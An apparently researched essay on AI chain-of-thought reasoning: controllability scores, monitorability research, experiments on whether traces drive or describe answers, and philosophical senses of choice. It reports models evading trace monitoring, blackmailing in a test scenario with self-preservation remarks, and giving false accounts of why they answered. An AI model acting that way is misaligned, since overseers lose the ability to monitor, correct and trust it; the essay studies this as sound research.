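According to the same guidance, OpenAI's interface returns a model's earlier reasoning as separate items that accompany the conversation. Starting with GPT-6.2, the interface drops these items if it detects that the application has edited the earlier conversation or switched to an older model version. Application developers therefore can't rewrite the conversation and have the model continue from its original reasoning.

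### How often GPT-6 Astra obeys rules about its trace

Developers have begun to publish measurements of how well their models control their written reasoning traces. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would track chain-of-thought controllability from GPT-5.4 onward. The tests come from CoT-Control, the researchers' collection of problems paired with rules for the trace. In the September system card and a later appendix to it, OpenAI gives the following results for traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long.

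| Model | Traces that obeyed their rule |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra appeared on all three question sets OpenAI used and for all eight types of rule. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller rise, on all three sets but not for every type of rule. Two models of the same generation can therefore differ greatly in this respect.

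OpenAI compares traces of similar length because, as the March tests showed, models control longer ones less well. Suppose a model obeys 80% of rules in short traces and 20% in long ones. Its overall score is 74% if nine in ten of its traces are short (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), but 26% if nine in ten are long, even though its score at each length hasn't changed. Astra tends to write shorter traces than its predecessor, so comparing their overall scores would have favored Astra.

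For the same reason, the 15.4% that GPT-5.2 scored in March is not directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%. The March figure averages over traces of every length and includes software and tool-use tasks. The September figures cover one range of lengths and only question-answering, though OpenAI found that results on these questions correlated closely with those on the full collection. The Decoder reports a score of 0.3% from GPT-5.4's system card, but for traces of 10,000 characters. At about four characters per token in English, that is about 2,500 tokens, twice the upper end of the September range. The rise from 0.3% for GPT-5.4 to 1.7% for GPT-5.5 may therefore be due entirely to shorter traces.

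Matching by length is also an imperfect correction. Each model determines the length of its own traces, so the problems on which Astra uses 1,000 tokens may be harder than those on which GPT-5.5 uses 1,000. Obeying a rule can also shorten the trace, since a model that complies at once doesn't use hundreds of tokens reasoning about whether to comply. These effects could distort the exact ratios, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between 1.7% and 60.9%.

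One of OpenAI's examples illustrates the higher score. The models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing the rule and then broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols, with little more than 20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3/2) ≈ 54.2. Astra wrote out the calculation in alternating letters and got 54.13. All three chose the correct answer, and Sol and Astra used essentially the same method, except that Sol rounded one quantity at the start. Astra had much better control of its wording, but the example gives no evidence of control over the method.

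Another rule told the models not to reason about the question and to think of something else. The question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra's trace described a sunlit desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and then Astra gave the correct answer. The trace contained no step towards that answer, so the network must have found it without the trace's help. This is not very difficult, because the question mainly requires recalling a name. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also answered correctly, but they mentioned a candidate answer in their traces.

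The cause of the increase is still unclear. Controllability fell when OLMo-3's developers trained their model with rewards, but OpenAI found that Astra's rose during this stage. In November 2026 Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI studied two abilities that make models harder to monitor: controlling the trace and solving problems without one. They found that models get better at solving problems without a trace when the base model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes to the architecture. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. OpenAI's earlier statement that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control may be right, but architecture may still affect how much Astra can do without a trace.

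There is no sign of a reversal in later versions. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This is only indirect evidence about controllability, because evading a monitor is a different skill from obeying a rule about capitals.

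### Short and empty traces

Astra's traces are also shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI noticed this in tests where a second model reads a trace and answers a question about what the first model did. For most trace lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's traces than with Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to short traces that omit or weaken the evidence the second model needs. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed once the traces were long and of similar length.

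A reader can't tell from an empty trace followed by "47" whether the model used Route A, used Route B or remembered the answer. OpenAI's interpretation is that Astra has both less need and less tendency to write its reasoning down. The two are hard to separate from outside, because a model that could do without a trace may have learned to write one anyway, just as a person who can do a sum mentally may still write it out.

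Commercial incentives probably favour brevity because customers pay by the token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor with 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK. Output tokens include the answer, so these figures don't show how much shorter the reasoning became.

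A user can instead raise the effort level, which generally gives a reader a longer trace to examine. This can also change what the trace mentions. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found remarks about possibly being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at the maximum. A longer trace has more room for any kind of remark, so the increase doesn't show that Astra solved the tasks differently.

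### Written norms for reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents on how they want their models to behave, but these contain little about which steps a model should take. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model's reasoning can be exploratory, but it should lead continuously into the final response and reflect the true reasons for what Claude does. Either Route A or Route B would meet this standard, unless the model had simply remembered "47" and worked through Route A to justify it.

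OpenAI's Model Spec treats the chain of thought as a hidden message that users and application developers see at most in summary. One reason it gives is that the chain may contain material unacceptable in an answer, such as a draft reply that breaks the rules. The model may consider such a reply as long as it doesn't send it.

That latitude goes back to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. When OpenAI introduced the model in September 2024, it wrote that people could monitor the model's thoughts only if the model was free to express them unaltered. OpenAI therefore would not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or users' preferences.

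OpenAI's commitment is only to avoid grading the chain of thought (CoT) during reward training. In deliberative alignment, it still fine-tunes models on chains that refer to its safety policies, which affects what later chains contain. For Astra, it writes that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". A reward based only on answers can still indirectly change how the model writes its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

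Keeping to the rule takes some care. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some models. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models' chains of thought. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's argument in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised.

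### Why a developer might leave the route open

One reason is performance. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a 2023 research project whose results convinced OpenAI that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes the achievement as unlocking pretrained models' ability "to form their own chains of thought". DeepSeek-AI had a similar reason for leaving worked solutions out of R1-Zero's training.

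Specifying the reasoning steps of a general-purpose model is also impractical. OpenAI sells the same model for spreadsheets, legal work and software, and no one could write down a suitable sequence of steps for every task. A refund system handles a much narrower range of tasks, so its developer can put the essential steps into code.

Monitoring is a third reason, and the one with the most support across companies. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that reading traces for signs of misbehaviour is imperfect but promising. It warns that this opportunity may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* names continued scaling and changes in training procedure or data sources as possible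 threats. If a model learned to write traces that please a grader, those traces would match the prescription but be weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of the company's research.

It doesn't follow that a developer must leave the trace entirely alone. In December 2026, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information. With Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer, its textbook form is

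$$I(R; A \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, R),$$

where H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a model answers the divisibility question with 47 on half of its attempts and 53 on the other half, because it sometimes forgets to subtract the overlap. A reader who knows only the question faces one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the trace always shows whether the model subtracted, the uncertainty falls to zero and the mutual information is one bit. If the trace describes a ceramic mug every time, the mutual information is zero.

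This reward needs no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It also doesn't prescribe a method, since Route A and Route B can be equally informative. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for instance because they had been trained to be brief or to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

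One limit of the approach, visible in the formula, is that a trace can predict an answer without containing the steps that produced it. A model could remember "47", write it at the top of the trace and earn the full reward for being informative. The results are still a good reason to doubt that training on the trace always makes it less useful. However, they come from models prepared for research, and it is an open question whether the method would work as well in training a system like Astra.

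### What outsiders can check

OpenAI ran the controllability tests on its own models and chose which range of lengths to quote. The company considers the result it published bad news, so it is unlikely to have been deliberately flattering itself. But outsiders can't fully repeat the test without the raw traces.

Raw reasoning traces are hard to get. Ronacher presumes that for closed models, another model redacts and summarises the trace before users see it. Customers may not realise this. In the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one user assumed that Claude's visible reasoning was complete, and others replied that Anthropic uses a summariser. One of them quoted the system card for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic says it chose to summarise longer reasoning. A summary of a divisibility trace might read "counted both groups and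 corrected for the overlap" and leave out a failed attempt at Route B.

Even professional testers get limited access. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces.

The largest gap in what developers report concerns training. OpenAI has published only a few general sentences on how Astra learned to reason, saying that it filtered diverse data and used reinforcement learning, through which its models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. In METR's experiments, 240 examples of compliant traces were enough to raise controllability noticeably. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra's training data included something similar, and OpenAI wrote in September that it was still investigating the cause.

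## Whether the written route is the one the model took

Even a complete raw trace would show outsiders only what a model wrote. A developer who controls that text controls the reasoning route only if the text affects the computation or accurately describes it. The text affects the computation if different text would have led to a different answer. It accurately describes the computation if the network carried out the steps written there.

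A model's answer can depend on its written trace even if the trace doesn't fully report how the model reached it, and the reverse is also possible. If a model writes "33 + 20 − 6" and uses those numbers to get 47, its answer depends on the trace, even if it found the 6 in some way the trace doesn't mention. If it instead remembers 47 and writes "I have seen this exercise before", the report is accurate, but deleting that sentence might not change the answer.

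### Putting words into a trace

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose requests for which one item was almost always on the list. Einstein, for example, appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

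The reason given in the sentence was either extreme (Einstein was human and the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name). After each answer, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. The table gives average percentages.

| Model | Usual item listed, nothing inserted | Listed after extreme reason | Listed after plausible reason | Extreme reason acknowledged | Plausible reason acknowledged |
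| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly drove the answers. But the models did not acknowledge the extreme reason in over 90% of cases overall, and usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the plausible reasons much more often.

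It is harder to say why the models left the reasons out. An answer counted as an acknowledgement only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true acknowledgement rates may be somewhat higher. In a separate case study, the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 in the system prompt that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without its permission. One acknowledgement in the main experiment also mentions a private section, which suggests that the prompt there was similar. If so, the models may have left the reasons out because they had been told their reasoning was private.

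Hao and colleagues argue that the omissions are systematic, because Qwen3-8B's activations during the false explanations resembled those associated with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlations varied a good deal between items and the highest was 0.56.

The case study also found that the position of the text affected how the model explained its answer. When the researchers put an instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 attributed it to the user and later said so. When they put the same words in the trace, the model treated the omission as its own decision and later gave the user an unrelated reason for it.

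Text in a trace doesn't always determine the answer, however. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted complete correct solutions into traces for AIME 2024 problems. The models often doubted the solution, kept reasoning and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. In one case, a model accepted the correct answer only about 3,000 tokens later, and then because it seemed to be running out of time. The study was preliminary and covered three small or distilled models. A plausible reason for the difference is that nothing in a request for great scientists contradicts the inserted sentence, whereas a model working on a competition problem may already have written several pages that support a different answer.

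The effect of inserted text also depends on where the text comes from. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair. The researchers tried to prevent the blackmail by adding a sentence to the trace that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on average. The researchers then had the model continue its own trace many times and kept a continuation that expressed the same idea. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated blackmail entirely.

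Handwritten edits can therefore make a trace look less influential than it is, because a model may ignore or correct a sentence it would never have written at that point. For the same reason, forcing the first line of Route B into a trace may work poorly for a developer if the model would hardly ever write such a line itself.

### Which sentences change the answer

A long trace contains restatements, recalled facts, plans, calculations and checks, and they need not all matter equally. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the influence of each sentence by resampling. They stopped a trace just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence S:

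$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model answers 47 on 90% of attempts when it keeps a sentence and on 60% when it replaces that sentence, and otherwise answers 53. The sentence's importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

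Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including decisions to go back, had the most influence. Calculations had less. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. That is one too many, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal. This gave 419,430, and from that the correct answer, 19. The chance of a correct final answer had been falling before that sentence and rose sharply with it.

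That is about as close as these experiments come to showing a written choice of method changing the outcome. An older technique, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, did not detect the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence led to.

The evidence is narrow, though. It comes mainly from 20 traces by one distilled model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers also chose problems that this model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A sentence in the trace can more easily change the answer to such problems, so the results provide little evidence about questions the model nearly always gets right.

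Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested more models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* and found that many steps had hardly any influence. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, asked for an immediate answer, and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, then averaged the two changes. If altering a step lowers the confidence from 95% to 94% in the first case and from 30% to 20% in the second, the step's score is (0.01 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.055.

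On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead.

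Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps decorative, which may be too strong for some of them. A sentence such as "let me convert to decimal instead" has no numbers to alter and affects the reasoning only later, so a method that changes numbers and asks for an immediate answer is badly suited to detecting its effect. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which agrees with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that calculations often follow almost automatically once the model has settled on a plan.

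Resampling can also test whether a model acted for the reason it gives. In the blackmail scenario, some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model may repeat such an idea after someone removes it, so Macar and colleagues kept removing it until it stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation took only about one to four attempts to eliminate, and their absence barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Their importance scores were between 0.001 and 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes, a change from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

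The experiment indicates that the sentences about survival didn't lead to the blackmail, even though someone reading those traces would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself. The experiment doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive somewhere in the network.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

If an answer is already settled when the trace begins, the trace can't have produced it. Researchers check for this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict something about a model from its activations.

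*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model to multiple-choice questions from their internal activations. It compared the probes with a second language model that read the trace up to the same point and reported whether it indicated an answer. If a probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the text lags behind information already inside the network.

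The size of the lag depended on the questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall across school and university subjects, the probes were accurate from the beginning, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, both started near chance and improved together. The researchers calculated the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged somewhat even on the hard questions.

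When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the phrase "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning started. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's top prediction was at first an answer that would be right in Python 2, and it changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

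In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations and sudden realisations per step as the others. A "wait" in a trace is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, though Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether the internal change came before or after the words.

Some decisions about actions also seem to form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call an outside tool, such as a search function. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe could separate the cases that would end in a tool call from the rest. It scored above 0.9 for both models on each of two sets of tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

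The researchers then computed the average difference in activations between the two kinds of case and added or subtracted it within the network to push the model towards or away from a tool call. At the greatest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction. A vector taken from an unrelated decision reversed none.

In one example, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without the vector, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With the vector added, it wrote that the tool was for adjusting volume but that the user might want the song anyway, and it set the volume to 100. The trace presented this action as the conclusion of an argument, although the vector had pushed the model toward it. As in the hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built, numbers added inside the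 network changed what the model wrote next.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title, which suggests that the model decides first and thinks afterwards. A probe may be detecting features of the request, such as the absence of a suitable tool, that make a decision likely before the model has made it. The researchers also kept adding their vector while the model was reasoning, so they didn't isolate the effect of its state at the start. The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the reasoning in a little over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

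### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Probes can show that a network has an answer available without showing how it found that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced some of the steps. They built a more interpretable approximation of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features that respond to recognisable things such as "a number ending in 6". They could then follow which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

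When Claude had to add 36 and 59, the work went through parallel pathways:

- One pathway estimated the size of the result. It combined "about 36" with "about 60" and arrived at a sum somewhere near 92.
- Another dealt only with the last digits. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrived at "ends in 5".
- Later features combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

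The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the pathways the researchers had traced didn't carry a 1. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training to predict text produced whatever internal method worked, while its explanations imitate the ones people write.

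Claude gave this description after answering, so it can't have produced the answer, and it is evidence about explanations more than about chains of thought. The same study also looked at written reasoning. Asked to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down, Claude wrote that the root was 0.8, and the tracing indicated that it had calculated this. Asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, it couldn't calculate the cosine. When the user said they had got 4, Claude again wrote 0.8, but this time it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. The written step was the same in both cases, and only the tracing showed that Claude had reached it differently.

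Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also describes an approximation of the network, which can miss parts of the computation. The addition circuit is therefore good evidence that the schoolbook description was wrong, but it may not fully describe how Claude adds.

A developer might hope to bypass the written reasoning by asking a model to direct its internal computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested a very simple version of this. He told Claude models to write out a given sentence about an old photograph while thinking about aquariums, and measured how strongly their activations represented aquariums. The representation was weaker when he told them not to think about aquariums, but still stronger than for unrelated words. In some newer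 models it had faded by the last layers, so the thought was present inside the network but was not being carried into the text.

This is some control over internal states, but much less than a model would need to follow a method. Keeping a topic active is much easier than silently counting in blocks of 15. Lindsey also notes that a simple mechanism might be enough to explain the result, such as one that marks whatever the prompt emphasises as worth attending to.

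He also tested whether models could notice a change in their own states, by adding the activations for a concept and asking whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. If a model usually misses a thought placed directly in its network, its reports of the steps it used are not dependable either.

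### Correct answers from invalid steps

A trace can also fail because its steps don't justify the answer, and checking for this requires no access to the network. For most problems, people have to judge whether the steps are valid, but Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems for which a program could check each step. They trained small, 124-million-parameter models from scratch on such problems and their solutions.

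In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs in a salt marsh, the model has to add the glands to the other organ as one of its steps. The checker compares the quantities used in each step with those the step should use. It also tests whether the trace can be parsed, whether it uses only quantities it has already defined, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

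If the model adds the number of manatees to the number of other organs, the result is right, because there happen to be 21 of both. The step is still invalid, because it would give a wrong answer if the marsh had 20 manatees and nothing else changed.

The models were trained only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations. The table gives results for the hardest problems in that range and for longer ones.

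| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those traces that fail only when compared with the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with invalid traces. About half of those traces had no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them carefully with the problem to find anything wrong. A developer who checked traces only on familiar problems would have had almost no warning of this.

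The researchers then trained some models on solutions that belonged to different problems. These models still answered 81.7% of ordinary problems correctly, but a model trained to answer without any trace got 87.6%, so the irrelevant traces did not help.

In one version, the researchers jumbled the words and numbers in the first 30% of a solution's sentences and left the rest intact. On problems with 15 operations, this model answered 74.9% correctly, compared with 24.7% for the model without traces. None of its traces passed the checker, as expected given the jumbled opening, but writing them evidently helped the model. The intact sentences at the end may account for much of the benefit.

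A trace can also have few unnecessary steps because the training examples had none. Models trained on such examples wrote almost no unnecessary steps, and earlier researchers took their absence as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, it usually did the same.

They conclude only that a right answer, a valid trace and a trace that looks well planned are different things, and that the connection between them can weaken on unfamiliar problems. They did not measure whether the traces reflected the internal computation, and they say that an invalid trace doesn't prove that no useful reasoning took place. They also don't claim that the percentages apply to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger and trained differently.

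### A working part or a partial account

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers in that study, takes the most sceptical view of traces. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he compares them to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. The article also cites a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Wei and colleagues had found no such benefit, but their models had no training with dots.

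Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He dismisses some of the sceptical results as products of a training quirk that newer models don't have. He may be right about particular failures, but outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on OpenAI's closed models without the raw traces. The chain of thought that OpenAI published for a celebrated mathematical proof was a rewritten summary.

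An experiment with hints is the best reason to treat the meaning of the text and its usefulness as separate questions, which neither view does. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They collected 40 traces that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the remark from the question, gave the model the opening part of one of these traces, and let the model finish it.

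As the researchers supplied more of the trace, the model chose the professor's answer more often, even though it had not seen the professor's remark in these runs. The influence built up gradually rather than entering at one faulty step. When the model had seen the remark, it wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the bias came from doubts it did not raise. The traces drove the answers but did not fully explain them, because they never mentioned the remark.

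Whether a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. The case that it does is strongest for long problems that the model can't finish internally. The limit on opaque serial depth gives a theoretical reason to expect this, and the results on GPQA-Diamond and hard competition problems support it. On such problems, a developer who gets the model to write a different plan has a good chance of changing how it solves the problem. The written steps may still contain errors, which are probably more likely on less familiar problems.

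On recall questions and short sums, the network can often reach the answer without relying on the written trace, so the trace is an account that may or may not be accurate. This is very likely true of the divisibility question for a large model, so a trace that follows Route A would reveal little about how the model found 47.

Decisions without a single right answer, such as whether to call a tool, whom to interview or whether to blackmail someone, are the most difficult case. Changing the text of the trace often changes the decision, so the trace has some influence, but the stated reasons have proved least reliable for these decisions. When Macar and colleagues had a small model screen job applicants, its decisions varied with the ethnicity and gender that the names suggested. The traces almost never mentioned either, and instead discussed matters such as whether the applicant was overqualified.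 A developer could require such a model to assess experience first and qualifications second, and every trace could follow that order while the name still influenced what the model wrote under each heading.

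## What choosing a route would require

When no developer has prescribed a route, people often say that the model chose its own. A user who watches a model start on Route A, stop, and solve the problem by Route B will probably say this. "Chose" can mean several things, some of which are plainly true of today's models and some of which have little evidence behind them. Philosophers also disagree about how far people choose their own thoughts, which affects what it is fair to ask of a machine.

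### Four senses of choice

In the weakest sense, a choice is a random draw. Suppose again that a model takes Route A on 80% of its attempts at the divisibility question and Route B on 20%. The draw is made with random numbers by a sampling program that isn't part of the network. If two attempts differ only in those numbers, nothing about the question or the routes explains why one attempt took Route B.

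The 80% and 20% come from training, though, and they vary with the question. A model might favour Route B whenever one end of the range is a multiple of 15, because solutions in blocks often followed such ranges in its training text. The model would then be selecting a route by a learned rule, which may be unrelated to how well Route B works.

Selection responds to reasons when the route depends on something that counts for or against it. Any 15 consecutive integers contain exactly seven that are divisible by 3 or 5. Route B is therefore especially convenient when the length of the range is a multiple of 15, because no numbers are left over. An experimenter could separate this reason from the superficial cue:

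| Range | One end is a multiple of 15 | Length is a multiple of 15 | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | no | no | 47 |
| 1 to 150 | yes | yes | 70 |
| 15 to 115 | yes | no | 48 |
| 8 to 157 | no | yes | 70 |

A model that follows the cue would use Route B more often for 1 to 150 and 15 to 115, while one that follows the reason would use it more often for 1 to 150 and 8 to 157. Training would have produced the tendency in both cases, so the difference is in what the model responds to. This difference is also a matter of degree, since a model might follow the reason in familiar problems but not in unfamiliar ones.

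In the most demanding sense, choosing a route requires the system to represent the route as the one it is taking, along with its reasons, and to be able to use that representation to revise the route. On the range from 8 to 157, a model might begin Route A, notice that it has to correct every count for the numbers below 8, and switch to ten blocks of seven. If the user then said that the range ended at 160, the model would recognise that its reason for switching no longer held and reconsider. Writing that it has done this isn't enough, because the reason it states may not have influenced the route.

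One attempt can involve several of these. The length of the range might raise the probability of Route B from 20% to 70%, and a random draw then selects the route. A system can respond to reasons before the last step even if that step is random.

### Choice as part of the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can decide whether a system has beliefs and goals by checking whether attributing them helps predict its behaviour, without looking for a special ingredient. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and he counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from it as an intentional system. If we can predict a model's route across many new problems by assuming that it wants the right total and believes that the range makes ten full blocks, then the attribution is correct in the only sense Dennett thinks we need.

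List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on this idea. By free will he means the ordinary capacity to choose and control one's actions, and he gives three conditions for it:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

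The condition about alternatives seems to exclude any computer that runs a deterministic program. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question always leads to the same route. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. At the hardware level, the machine's exact state allows only one outcome. At the level of agency, we describe the system by what it believes and wants, and many machine states fit the same description. Some of those states could lead to Route A and others to Route B, so both routes are possible for the agent.

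This shows that determinism in the machine doesn't rule out alternative routes, but it also makes alternatives easy to find. Suppose a model takes Route A when asked about "3 or 5" and Route B when asked about "5 or 3". Its beliefs and goals are presumably the same in both cases, so both routes are open in List's sense, yet the variation looks like noise. Whether the model chooses its route therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions.

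For a mental state to causally control an action, List requires that the system would not have performed the action without that state, and that it still would have performed it with the state in other similar circumstances. For a model that switches to Route B, the relevant state might be an internal representation that the range contains ten full blocks. An experimenter would remove that representation and see whether the model stays with Route A, then add it under different wordings of the problem and see whether the model switches. Since models behave probabilistically, the experimenter would have to compare how often the model switches in each condition. The resampling experiments in the previous section did something similar with written plans, which are easier to find than internal states.

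List doesn't want to count every optimising program as having free will. A chess computer seems to consider its moves and pick the best, but we can also describe it as a fixed function from each position to the next move. Because that description works without mentioning choice, he declines to attribute free will to the computer. He concedes in a footnote that defining the function may require the goals that the description was supposed to eliminate. The description is also impractical, because nobody could write out the function for every chess position. If an explanation has to be usable by people, the chess computer may be closer to making choices than List wants.

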